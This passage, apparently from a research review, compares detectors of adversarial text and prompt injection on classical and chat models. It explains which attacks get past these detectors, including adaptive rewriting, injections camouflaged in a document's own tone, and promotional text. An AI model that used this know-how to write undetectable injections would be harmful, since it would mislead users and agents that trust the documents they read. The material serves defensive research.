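Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.04 is the distance between the two thresholds in standard deviations. The formula lowers the detection rates from 51.1% to about 15% and from 21.5% to about 3%. At the stricter threshold, perplexity would miss roughly 85% to 97% of these word swaps on BERT, which is close to the miss rates for rewritten texts on chat models. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that perplexity was already a weak detector on older victim models.

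### Asking a language model to find the attack

The prompted detector receives a text and answers yes or no. It caught every successful injection (about 440 against Llama-3-70B and seven against GPT-4o) and raised no false alarms on the corresponding clean texts, but it missed 92% to 100% of the rewritten texts.

The detector flagged clean texts more often than rewritten ones in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset, victim model and rewriting method, so it was not detecting rewriting. In the test where Dynamic Deceptor rewrote toxic comments to fool Llama-3-70B, it flagged 31% of the clean texts and none of the rewritten ones. The clean texts were toxic too, so the detector probably reacted to their hostile language, which the rewriting had softened.

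Sultana and colleagues also used a different prompt for each kind of attack. They asked the model to look for injected instructions in one prompt and for subtle changes meant to manipulate a model in the other. An operator who does not know which attack to expect would have to use both. With the second prompt, the model wrongly flagged up to 32% of clean texts and caught almost no attacks.

The perfect result on injections also depended on the prompt's wording. Sultana and colleagues first tried a prompt from Liu and colleagues that asks whether the text may be sent to a superintelligent chatbot. It caught every injection but also flagged 92% of clean spam text messages and 86% of clean toxic comments. It flagged none of the clean film review sentences in SST-2, so harmful content seems to have triggered the false alarms. Lin and colleagues used a similar question to detect injections in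 text messages, and its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68.

CombinedAttack does not disguise its instructions, so catching all of these injections does not show that the detector would catch others. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested existing defences on more varied and adaptive injections and found them less successful than their developers had reported.

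Liu and colleagues describe two other ways to detect injections, but neither suits reworded text. In known-answer detection, the defender tells the model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the string is missing from the reply, something in the text has probably overridden the defender's instruction. A reworded spam message contains no instruction that could override it. Response-based detection flags replies that are not valid answers to the task, but a model that has been fooled into answering "not spam" has given a valid answer.

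### How many attacks succeed undetected

On Spam Detection, the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of successful attacks, so the miss rates are percentages of successful attacks and can be multiplied by the success rates. Llama-3-70B classified 297 of the 300 messages correctly before the attack.

| | Injection | Rewriting (Dynamic Deceptor) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 200 of 297 (67.3%) | 182 of 297 (61.3%) |
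| Missed by windowed perplexity | 14 of 200 (7.0%) | 178 of 182 (97.8%) |
| Undetected success rate | 14 of 297 (4.7%) | 178 of 297 (59.9%) |

Without a detector, injection was slightly more successful than rewriting, but nearly 13 times as many rewritten messages as injections got past the detector.

Windowed perplexity worked best against injections on the Spam Detection dataset. The next table gives approximate undetected success rates against Llama-3-70B on all five datasets.

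| Dataset | Injection, windowed perplexity | Injection, prompted detector | Rewriting, windowed perplexity | Rewriting, prompted detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS Spam | 14% | 0% | 64% | 60% |
| Hateful tweets | 100% | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Toxic comments | 44% | 0% | 86% | 86% |
| LIAR | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Spam Detection | 5% | 0% | 60% | 59% |

Windowed perplexity gave no protection against injections on the hateful tweets and LIAR datasets. Rewriting clearly outperformed injection on every dataset only with the prompted detector. Detecting injections hardly matters for GPT-4o, since at most 5.8% succeeded even without a detector.

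These results compare rewriting with injection, which has a different aim and leaves different traces. They do not show whether rewriting is harder to detect than misspellings or word swaps when used against the same chat model, because Sultana and colleagues did not run the detectors on the few PromptAttack texts that succeeded.

### Paraphrasing the text again

Sultana and colleagues also tested a defence that paraphrases each text before the victim model classifies it. They measured how often this restored the correct label. Since each task has only two labels, this figure is also the share of attacks that a detector would catch if it flagged every text whose label changed after paraphrasing.

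Paraphrasing restored the correct label 14% to 40% of the time for rewritten spam, but at most 10% of the time for rewritten tweets, toxic comments and false statements. Injections against Llama-3-70B were less stable on most datasets, and paraphrasing corrected 88.5% of those on Spam Detection.

This fits the theoretical expectation that removing a few words from a fully rewritten text would not correct its label. But there is another explanation for the hateful and toxic texts. Sultana and colleagues note that language models tend to remove hostility when they paraphrase, so a second paraphrase may move the text further toward the label the attacker wants. They did not measure how often paraphrasing changes the label of clean texts, so the false-positive rate of a detector based on paraphrasing is unknown.

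### Measuring the victim's response

The detectors that did best on classical classifiers watch how the victim reacts to small changes. UniGuardian applies this idea to models that generate text. It needs the model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, so it is meant for the company that runs the model. It has five steps:

1. Let the model answer the prompt normally.
2. Make many copies of the prompt and mask a few random words in each. A 100-word prompt gets 200 copies with about four masked words each.
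3. Feed the model each masked prompt followed by the original answer, and record the logits at each token of that answer.
4. Compute how far the logits have moved for each masked copy i:

 Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢⱼ) − σ(L_bⱼ))²

Here k is the number of tokens in the answer, Lᵢⱼ and L_bⱼ are the logits at token j with the masked and the original prompt respectively, and σ maps each logit to the range from 0 to 1. The suspicion score of the prompt is the number of standard deviations by which the largest S lies above the average S of all copies.

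If an injected command controls the answer, masking part of it should change the logits much more than masking other words. Lin and colleagues tested this on four chat models with the same blunt injection and counted only successful attacks. The table gives the AUROC on SST-2, SMS Spam and a set of open questions.

| Victim | SST-2 | Open questions | SMS Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 (3B) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
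| Llama 8B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 70B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Detection did not become steadily harder with larger victim models. This is one of the few tests that change the chat model while keeping the attack and the detection method the same. However, the victim models come from three model families, and a larger model is not necessarily more robust.

To create adversarial text, Lin and colleagues added a short tag to each sentence, such as a hashtag or an emoticon, that expressed the opposite emotion. These tags fooled the small models less than 1% of the time, so the team tested detection only on the two large ones. UniGuardian had an AUROC of 0.80 and 0.81 on SST-2 and 0.75 and 0.77 on a dataset of emotions. Perplexity reached 0.63 on SST-2 and 0.53 on the emotion dataset, and a prompted detector scored between 0.56 and 0.68. Some of these texts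 may not be adversarial in the strict sense, since a sad hashtag after a cheerful sentence can make the whole message sarcastic.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that extensive paraphrasing weakens UniGuardian's signal and that it is not intended for prompts rewritten entirely in another style. Sultana and colleagues did not test a detector of this kind, although they could have computed the logits of Llama-3-70B. It is therefore an open question how well victim-response detectors would catch label-changing rewrites on chat models.

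### Classifiers trained to recognise attacks

Ergün and Onan (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Detection in Large Language Models*, report much better detection. They trained eleven classifiers, from naive Bayes to neural networks, on 39,648 examples. GPT-3.5 wrote ordinary questions on ten topics, and the researchers altered some by inserting a misleading word or phrase, or adding a misleading sentence before, within or after the question. Ten language models then answered the questions.

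The best classifier, which combined a CNN and an LSTM, had an accuracy above 97% on every task when given the prompts. In distinguishing altered prompts from unaltered ones, naive Bayes scored 91% and all the other classifiers scored close to 100%.

Ergün and Onan attribute these scores to the distinctive wording of the altered prompts. The classifiers may have learned only the patterns of one way of writing attacks, as some detectors did when PWWS kept reusing the same replacements. Repeated prompts may also have made the task easier. Since ten models answered the questions, the same prompt probably appears several times in the data. Unless the researchers kept the copies together when they split the data, the classifiers could have seen test prompts during training.

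The classifiers did far worse when they saw only the model's response. Their best accuracy at deciding whether the prompt had been altered was 68%. In a separate task, they classified attacks from the response as word-level or sentence-level. The claim that word-level attacks are among the hardest to detect is based on the classifiers' difficulty recognising them in this task, but the task measures how well a classifier sorts known attacks by type. When the classifiers read the prompts, they recognised word-level attacks almost perfectly.

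The 97% figure is therefore consistent with the results on rewriting. Sultana and colleagues tested texts that had fooled the victim model, whereas Ergün and Onan do not report whether their altered questions misled the models. Ergün and Onan also trained their classifiers on the same kind of attack used in the test, an advantage that neither perplexity nor a prompted model had.

### Comparison with classical victims

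Fluent attacks can also be hard to detect when the victims are classical models. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes an attack in which a language model rewrites a text without querying the victim. On one disinformation dataset with BERT as the victim, its texts had an average perplexity of 26, compared with 194 for PWWS and 1,281 for BERT-ATTACK. WDR, the detector that deletes one word at a time, had an F1 of only 0.52 on this attack's texts.

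That score is weak evidence that fluency caused WDR to fail. In the same test, its F1 for TextFooler was only 0.55, although WDR detected more than 96% of TextFooler attacks in every test by Zhu and colleagues. Something else, perhaps the detector's training data, must have reduced its performance.

A test by Sultana and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They tested a BERT classifier fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments on toxic comments that Dynamic Deceptor had rewritten to fool Llama-3-70B or GPT-4o. BERT mislabelled 91% of the comments aimed at Llama-3-70B and 68% of those aimed at GPT-4o. Windowed perplexity had missed all the successful rewritten comments in both groups. Because its score does not depend on the victim, it would also miss every one that fooled BERT, provided that both tests used the same texts. Here the rewriting, not the chat-tuned victim, made the attacks hard to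 detect.

The following table sets results for the two kinds of victim side by side. FPR stands for false-positive rate.

| Victim | Attack | Detector | Metric | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Word swaps (BAE) | Perplexity | Detection at 10% FPR | 21.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
| BERT | Word swaps (BAE) | RTD-Guard | Detection at 10% FPR | 98.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
| BERT | Word swaps (TextFooler) on SST-2 | RDE | Detection at 10% FPR | 66.1% | Yoo and colleagues |
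| BERT | Older sentence-level attacks | TextShield | F1 | 0.80 | Shen and colleagues |
| BERT | Fluent generated text | WDR | F1 | 0.52 | *Q-FAKER* |
| GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B | Adaptive rewriting | Perplexity | Detection at 1% FPR | 0–23% | Sultana and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B | Adaptive rewriting | Prompted model | Detection at 0–32% FPR | 0–8% | Sultana and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B | Blunt injection | Windowed perplexity | Detection at 1% FPR | 0–93% | Sultana and colleagues |
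| Llama-3-70B | Blunt injection | Prompted model | Detection at 0% FPR | 100% | Sultana and colleagues |
| Qwen 32B, Llama 70B | Misleading tags on SST-2 | UniGuardian | AUROC | 0.80–0.81 | Lin and colleagues |
| Ten language models | Misleading words and sentences | Classifiers reading the prompt | Accuracy | 91% to nearly 100% | Ergün and Onan |

The rows for RTD-Guard (98.3%) and the prompted model (0–8%) differ in the victim, the attack, the detector, the texts and the false-positive rate. They share only the general task of finding texts that made a classifier err, so the gap between them does not show that attacks on chat models are almost impossible to detect.

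The most important difference between the classical tests and those on chat models is probably the attack. The classical tests mostly use programs that replace single words, while those on chat models use rewriting or injection. Researchers had good reason to change the attack, since simple edits no longer fool chat models often enough to test a detector. But the results now combine the effect of a stronger victim model with the effect of a better-written attack.

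Differences in the detectors used also make the results harder to compare. RTD-Guard and the other leading detectors for classical victim models respond to a few decisive or out-of-place words, and nobody in these studies tested them on adaptive rewriting against a chat model. Perplexity is the only detector in the table tested on both classical and chat models, and it was already weak on BERT.

### The missing experiment

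No published study appears to have kept the attack and the detector fixed while replacing a classical victim with a chat-tuned one. Several come close:

- *Q-FAKER* ran the same attack on fine-tuned classifiers and on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had no training on the task. It fooled the language models 3% to 13% of the time on spam and 9% to 44% on hate speech. The detector results, however, do not include a language model as the victim.
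- *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) compared attacks on BERT and on larger language models, and found the larger ones "not necessarily more robust than BERT".
- *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared detectors on four victim architectures and found that GradMask's performance depended heavily on the victim's capabilities. The same design could include a chat model.

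To separate the effect of chat tuning from that of model size, researchers could fine-tune a copy of one open language model as a classifier and compare it with the chat-tuned version of the same model answering a prompt. Including BERT would allow comparison with older work.

The same model should write the attacks on every victim model, because success rates can depend heavily on the attacker. In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2024), three chat models edited characters in hateful posts to get them past a BERT classifier. Their success rates ranged from 45% to 97%, depending on the attacking model and how many changes it could make at each step.

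Each attack would need two tests. In one, all victim models receive the same altered texts, so any difference in how often perplexity detects attacks must come from which attacks succeed. In the other, the attacker adapts to each victim model, which shows whether a stronger model also leads attackers to produce text that is harder to detect.

The detectors should include a perplexity test, a prompted model and at least one method that monitors the victim model's behavior. MLMD, which refills one word at a time, would suit a chat model because it needs only the victim's predicted label. The researchers would report each detector's miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate, both for successful attacks and for all attempts. They would also have people check that the altered texts still deserve their original labels.

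The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If simple edits fool a chat model 1% of the time, collecting 100 successful attacks takes about 10,000 attempts. Sultana and colleagues attacked about 100 texts in most datasets, so at that rate they could expect only one success in each. A false-positive rate of 1% measured on 100 clean texts is also unreliable, because it depends on a single text. Cost need not prevent a larger test. Dynamic Deceptor cost 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, so attacking 10,000 texts would cost about $700. Paying people to check the labels could well cost more.

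## Experiments with injected instructions written to match the surrounding document

In May 2026, Pai tested prompt injection by changing only the wording of the planted instruction and keeping the victim model, the detector and the attacker's aim the same. This separated the effect of a better-written attack from that of a stronger victim model, which the tests on rewritten spam and hate speech could not do.

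### One aim in two wordings

The study has 45 tasks, split equally between finance, law and general work such as summarising a news article. In each task, a model reads a document of 200 to 400 words and answers a question about it. The attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a recommendation to sell a stock. An open injection orders the model to give that answer, while a camouflaged injection presents it as an expert's judgement, in the vocabulary and tone of the document.

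Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial Google model from early 2025, each served as both victim and detector. As the victim, the model answered the question. As the detector, it saw three examples of undisguised injections and two clean documents, then labelled a new text "injected" or "clean".

| | Llama, open | Llama, camouflaged | Gemini, open | Gemini, camouflaged |
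|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 93.8% | 9.7% | 100% | 55.6% |
| Attack success rate | 18.9% | 11.8% | 55.4% | 65.9% |
| Undetected success rate, if the two are independent | 1.2% | 10.7% | 0% | 29.3% |

The difference between the two detection rates, which Pai calls the camouflage detection gap, was 84 percentage points for Llama and 44 for Gemini. For both models, the gap was widest in law and narrowest in finance. Neither detector caught a camouflaged injection if it had missed the open one with the same aim.

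The detectors also reported how confident they were. Llama missed 122 camouflaged injections and labelled 118 of them "clean" with high confidence. Gemini missed 60 and did the same for 58. Llama was just as confident about the few it caught, so sending only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer would not help.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) provides separate evidence that a matching document can hide an instruction. One public detector gave harmless-sounding instructions an average attack probability of 0.60 when meaningless filler surrounded them, but 0.007 inside a coherent document of the same length. The paper also reports that three public detectors classified the attacks they missed as benign with near certainty. This is largely because their thresholds for flagging an attack were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack they missed had to have a score close to zero.

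The camouflage detection gap can be misleading when used alone. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 11.1% of the open injections and none of the camouflaged ones. Its gap is only 11 points, far smaller than Llama's or Gemini's, although it is the worst detector of the three. Llama Guard screens for harmful content such as violence or hate speech, which a misleading stock recommendation doesn't contain, so its failure is weak evidence about detectors built for injections.

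### Combining success and detection

Llama followed camouflaged injections less often than undisguised ones, but about nine times as many camouflaged injections succeeded undetected. This estimate assumes that Llama is equally likely to follow an injection whether or not the detector flags it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses that an injection can be present without the attack succeeding, and that a detector may respond to wording without showing whether the attack controls the answer.

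Biswas tested whether detection and attack success were related for other injections and detectors. Against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the attacks that one detector missed succeeded 38% of the time, and those it caught succeeded 46% of the time. For a second detector, the figures were 44% and 37%. Both differences could be due to chance, so treating detection and success as independent was a fair approximation there. It may be less accurate in Pai's study, where the same model is both victim and detector.

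For Gemini, the main conclusion holds without the assumption. Its detector caught every open injection, so none succeeded undetected. Camouflaged injections succeeded 65.9% of the time and the detector caught only 55.6% of them, so at least 10.3% succeeded undetected. For Llama, the possible ranges for undetected success overlap, at 0% to 6.2% for open injections and 2.1% to 11.8% for camouflaged ones.

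Gemini was better at detecting injections but also more easily misled by them, which is evidence against any simple link between a model's strength and its robustness. As a detector it recognised every open injection, but as a victim it followed more than half of them. It must also have recognised and followed at least 21.5% of the camouflaged ones, because its detection and follow rates for those add up to 121.5%. A model that can recognise an injection evidently doesn't always use that ability while working on another task.

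Part of this result did not hold up in a second experiment. In June 2026, Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, returned to the same 45 tasks and added Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model. These are the success rates without any defence:

| Victim | Open | Camouflaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.9% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 22.2% |
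| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.4% |

Gemini was again easier than Llama to mislead with open commands, but the two were equally vulnerable to camouflaged text. The rate at which camouflaged injections misled Gemini had fallen by two thirds since the first study. The June experiment used only one form of open command, compared with 20 in the earlier one, but that cannot explain the drop for camouflaged injections.

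Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an open command, so every successful attack on it was camouflaged, which is the selection effect that theory predicts. Suppose an attacker makes equal numbers of open and camouflaged attempts, and the defender uses the Llama detector with its detection rates from May. If success and detection are independent, the detector would catch 51% of the successful attacks on Llama but only 10% of those on Claude Haiku. Undetected successes would still be less common on Haiku, at 6.5% of all attempts compared with 10.7% on Llama, because Haiku resists so many attacks.

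*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) reports a more extreme version of this pattern in product recommendations. Paeng altered one of 40 documents about wireless earbuds to favour a particular brand, then had models read all 40 and rank the products. The table shows how often the brand's product reached the top two.

| Model | Unaltered | Open command added | Promotional text added |
|---|---|---|---|
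| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% |

With the two Claude models, the open command backfired, while promotional text that would look normal to a human reader raised the rate. With only 50 trials per condition, the increase for Opus could be due to chance, but the increase for Sonnet could not. An attacker who learned from such results would write persuasive prose instead of commands.

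### Repairing the detector

The examples given to the detector in the first study included open injections but no camouflaged ones. Pai added three camouflaged examples, one for each subject area. Gemini's detection rate for camouflaged injections rose from 54.8% to 90.4%, while Llama's rose only from 11.1% to 19.4%. Detection of open injections hardly changed for either model.

By the same calculation as before, undetected success falls to about 6% for Gemini and 10% for Llama. Gemini had been the worse protected of the two and is now the better protected, even though it is no harder to mislead. Pai attributes this to a stronger model's ability to infer the general pattern from a few examples. This also means that the camouflaged texts contained clues that Gemini had missed only because its instructions didn't point to them.

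The repair may increase false positives, but Pai reports no false-positive rate. A detector that flagged every document containing a firm recommendation would also catch most of these injections, but it would be useless to a financial analyst, whose documents are full of recommendations.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from *PARSE*, in which Pai planted camouflaged text in real documents, including company filings, federal regulations and medical abstracts. A language model with knowledge of the subject area scored each sentence for how likely it was to be planted. It gave a high-risk score to 42.2% of the planted sentences and to none of the 104 genuine sentences with authoritative words such as "shall" or "must". If those 104 were a random sample, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 3%, so a long report with many such sentences could still produce false alarms. Pai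 could analyse only the 84 of 122 documents with usable records, and the attacker did not know about the scoring.

Another defence is to paraphrase the document before the victim model reads it, which might make the planted text sound less authoritative. On the 45 original tasks, Pai found that this cut the success rate of camouflaged injections from 14–22% to 3–10%. On the real documents in *PARSE*, it had almost no effect (24.6%, compared with 25.4% without paraphrasing), and the victim completed fewer of its legitimate tasks because the paraphrases left out figures it needed. The original documents were short texts made for the experiment, so the detection rates measured on them may not carry over to real documents either.

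### How far to trust the detection gap

The evidence on domain-camouflaged injection comes mainly from one author. In *PARSE*, Pai describes the May study as an unrefereed preprint and notes that no independent group has replicated it. The study used only 45 tasks, and testing several versions of each adds less information than new tasks would. A language model judged whether the attacks had succeeded, with a keyword check but no human evaluation. The test of Llama Guard used substitutes for the camouflaged texts because the originals had not been saved.

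The counts also contain small inconsistencies. Pai variously reports that Llama caught 13, 14 or 15 of the 135 camouflaged injections. Pai also states that 118 of the 122 misses were high-confidence and 12 were low-confidence, which adds up to 130. In a further experiment, three copies of Llama debated their answers, and Pai reports that this made camouflaged injections 9.9 times as successful. Starting from the reported 11.8%, that would be a success rate of 117%, so the comparison must use some other baseline.

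None of these slips could account for a gap of 84 points. The detector had seen only open commands and failed to recognise camouflaged ones, and three new examples mostly fixed this for one of the two models. The experiment therefore shows that camouflage defeats detectors designed for open commands, but not that camouflaged injections are undetectable.

### Judging a sentence by its context

Most injection detectors read the suspicious text without knowing what the user asked for. This makes some cases impossible to judge, since an instruction to delete old files is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news story. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector called CAD that takes the request and the surrounding text into account. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a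 text, and checks each sentence in four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of the sentence alone.
2. Compute the embedding of the user's request followed by the whole document, then do so again without the sentence, and subtract the second result from the first.
3. Give both results to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious.
4. Delete the sentence if the probability is above 0.5, and pass the remaining text to the agent.

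If φ is the embedding, q the request and d the document, the network's input for a sentence s is

x = [φ(s), φ(q, d) − φ(q, d without s)]

The first half represents what the sentence says, and the second half represents how much it changes the meaning of the surrounding text. An instruction unrelated to the request should change that meaning in an unusual way.

The researchers tested CAD on two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and the longer and more complex AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Static attacks used fixed wording, while in adaptive attacks another language model reworded each injection over six rounds in response to the results. Because CAD deletes whatever it detects, the attack success rate here is also the undetected success rate. For comparison, the table includes DataFilter, a language model trained to remove instructions from documents, and PIGuard, a classifier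 that reads only the text.

| Defence | Test | Tasks completed without attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | AgentDojo | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| DataFilter | AgentDojo | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 44.5% | 0% | 26.7% |
| CAD | AgentDojo | 57.6% | 0% | 8.0% |
| None | AgentDyn | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| DataFilter | AgentDyn | 40.0% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
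| PIGuard | AgentDyn | 20.0% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| CAD | AgentDyn | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

PIGuard blocked every static attack on AgentDojo, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeeded. Adaptive attacks weakened CAD much less. However, CAD also deleted some harmless sentences, so the agent completed 8 to 10 percentage points fewer tasks even when nobody attacked it. The results on AgentDyn are a better guide to how CAD would perform in new situations, because the researchers had modelled its training data on examples from AgentDojo.

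Training CAD on reworded attacks made it more robust but also more harmful to the agent's normal work. When these attacks had a weight of 5% in training, no adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent completed only 41.7% of its tasks when not under attack. On AgentDyn it completed 3.3%, too few for the detector to be useful there.

Context mainly helped CAD delete fewer legitimate sentences. On AgentDyn, a version of CAD that ignored the surrounding sentences let through even fewer adaptive attacks (4.9%) than the full version, but the agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks.

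Most attacks in these tests try to make the agent do something the user never asked for, such as sending money to a stranger. A context-aware detector can look for that conflict with the user's request. Pai's camouflaged injections lack this conflict because they answer the user's own question, but wrongly. CAD also keeps or deletes whole sentences, so if an attacker builds the instruction into a sentence the agent needs, CAD can't remove the instruction without deleting the rest of the sentence.

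### Can a detector read intent from text?

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) tested the value of context with 120 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same sentence, which is legitimate in one and an attack in the other. A small model trained to read the user's question together with the text judged both texts correctly in 75% of pairs. Three public classifiers that saw only the text did so in 54%, 27% and 9% of pairs, while random guessing would give 25%. A detector can therefore often tell whether the same words are an attack or harmless if the surroundings differ.

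The same model rarely flagged planted text that contained no instruction. It caught 99.4% of the injections in its main test, but only 2 of 300 fluent passages that stated false facts to mislead a model answering questions. Before its training on injections, it had flagged 14.3% of these passages. Rai considers such passages outside the detector's purpose, which was to find instructions that conflict with the user's request.

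*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in other defences. The researchers planted false information in the documents that a model used to answer questions, so that the attacker's aim and the user's task had the same form. Without a defence, 81% of attacks succeeded. The rate was still 81% with the detector PIGuard, 74% with Meta's PromptGuard and 44% with DataSentinel. A fourth detector reduced it to 1%, but only by rejecting nearly every clean document as well.

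There is a mathematical limit behind these failures. Let D be the largest difference between the share of planted passages and the share of honest passages that fall into any one set of texts. The texts a detector flags form such a set, so for every detector that reads only the text

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + D

If D is 0.3, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 31% of planted passages. A stronger model can come closer to that limit but cannot exceed it. If attackers write exactly what honest analysts write, D is zero, and no detector can do better than flagging passages at random.

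Current camouflage is far from perfect. The sentence scores in *PARSE* imply that D was roughly 0.4 or more between the planted sentences and honest ones in authoritative language. The repaired Gemini detector's results might imply an even higher value, but there is no way to tell without a false-positive rate. A stricter test would compare documents containing a planted recommendation with documents containing an honest one that was equally firm and equally at odds with the rest of the text. Honest experts sometimes disagree with the surrounding evidence, so a detector that flags every contradiction would flag their recommendations too.

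Information from outside the text can help detect injected instructions when the text alone is not enough. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that the security of an action depends on its context, including who gave the instruction, whether they had the authority to give it, and what the user wanted. In this view, a recommendation from a report's named author differs from the same words added by a stranger, and a record of who wrote each sentence would distinguish them. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about digital investigations, where checking an item against other sources can expose some manipulations that are invisible in the item alone.

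OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares detecting a well-developed injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do, for example by asking the user to confirm before the agent sends private information to a third party. Such limits work for attacks that need a risky action, but they offer less protection against a planted recommendation, because the answer itself is the harm. In 91 of the 141 successful attacks that Pai classified in the June study, the victim's answer had the same structure as a legitimate conclusion, so an output filter would have had little to detect.

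## Do human readers notice the attacks, and does the meaning survive?

People often notice when a program has swapped words in a text, but less often when a language model chose the replacements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, compared three word-swapping attacks, TextFooler, BAE and LLM-ATTACK, on BERT classifiers of film and restaurant reviews, with the same limits on what each could change. LLM-ATTACK uses a chat model to find synonyms that fit the sentence, and leaves names and pronouns alone. Two evaluators read the texts that had fooled BERT and judged 56.5% of TextFooler's to be computer-altered, compared with 39.1% of BAE's and 13.0% of LLM-ATTACK's. They also chose LLM-ATTACK's version as the most natural more than half of the time.

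Wang and colleagues used only two evaluators and give no figure for how often the evaluators suspected unaltered reviews. Both evaluators accepted a sentence saying that viewers would be "advantaged with some fine acting". LLM-ATTACK was also weaker than TextFooler under the same limits, succeeding 53.7% of the time on IMDB compared with 76.0%.

Two larger studies included unaltered texts. Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers a mix of original and attacked film review sentences and collected ten guesses for each. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). The survey covered nine word-swapping attacks on sentiment classifiers and used texts of up to 50 words. Each participant saw five attacked and five original texts and answered questions about their sentiment, grammar, clarity and origin.

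| Study | Attack | Attacked texts judged altered | Original texts judged altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TextFooler, with extra limits | 56.5% | Not given |
| | LLM-ATTACK | 13.0% | Not given |
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler | 57.0% | 18.6% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Nine attacks | 60.3% | 21.4% |

As detectors, these readers were mediocre. In the survey they flagged 51% to 66% of texts altered by BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, with a false-positive rate of 21%. On short film review sentences, the detector RDE, which checks how typical a classifier's internal features are, caught 48% to 66% of texts altered by the same three attacks, with half the false-positive rate. Readers probably do worse on long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing struggled to find synonym swaps in research papers even after being told that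 someone had attacked the text.

Readers are more suspicious of texts whose meaning is unclear. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants judged 87% of the attacked texts they rated "not clear" to be computer-altered, but only 26% of those they rated "very clear".

The evidence on grammar is harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues report that a grammar checker found more errors in half of TextFooler's texts than in the originals. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought that 40.6% of attacked texts contained new errors, but they were less suspicious of texts with errors (44.6%) than of texts without them (73.0%). This may be because the answers were reversed. Participants were asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. A reversal would also explain why they seemed to find fewer errors as the attacks changed more words.

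A chat model's rewrite is usually clear and grammatical, so readers should rarely find it suspicious. None of these studies tested that directly, since even LLM-ATTACK only swaps words.

### Whether the label survives

An attack is valid only if people would still give the altered text its original label. If a hateful message is no longer hateful after rewriting, the classifier is correct to label it non-hateful and the detector is correct not to flag it.

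Survey participants correctly labelled 88.8% of original texts but only 71.9% of attacked ones. The 17-percentage-point drop is a better estimate of the damage than the 28% of attacked texts they mislabelled, because readers also disagree with the official label of some unaltered reviews.

Validity varied widely between attacks. Readers agreed with the original label for 86% of TextFooler's texts but only 55% of BAE's, which is close to chance. BAE's texts nevertheless looked less suspicious than TextFooler's. BAE uses a language model to supply replacements that fit the context, and "bad" fits before "acting" as naturally as "fine" does. An attack can therefore look natural because it has replaced a word with its opposite.

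Whether the meaning survives also depends on the task. In *AdvExpander* (2020), crowd workers judged whether pairs of questions had the same meaning, and their accuracy fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's versions. One swap had changed a "mechanical" engineer to a "mechanised" one. Altered instructions seem to keep their meaning better. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers judged that at least 85% of a sample of attacked prompts had kept their meaning.

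*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the harshest estimate. The researchers applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, and only about 10% of the generated examples kept their original label according to at least four out of five annotators. This is a strict test, and the selection of examples may also have lowered the figure. The researchers kept only attacks that fooled three models, which favours texts whose correct label has changed, because good classifiers should all change their answer on those.

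Earlier studies were more favourable partly because of how they worded their questions. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, judges decided whether two sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when one changed word reverses the meaning. When they asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 out of 5, below the 4 they require.

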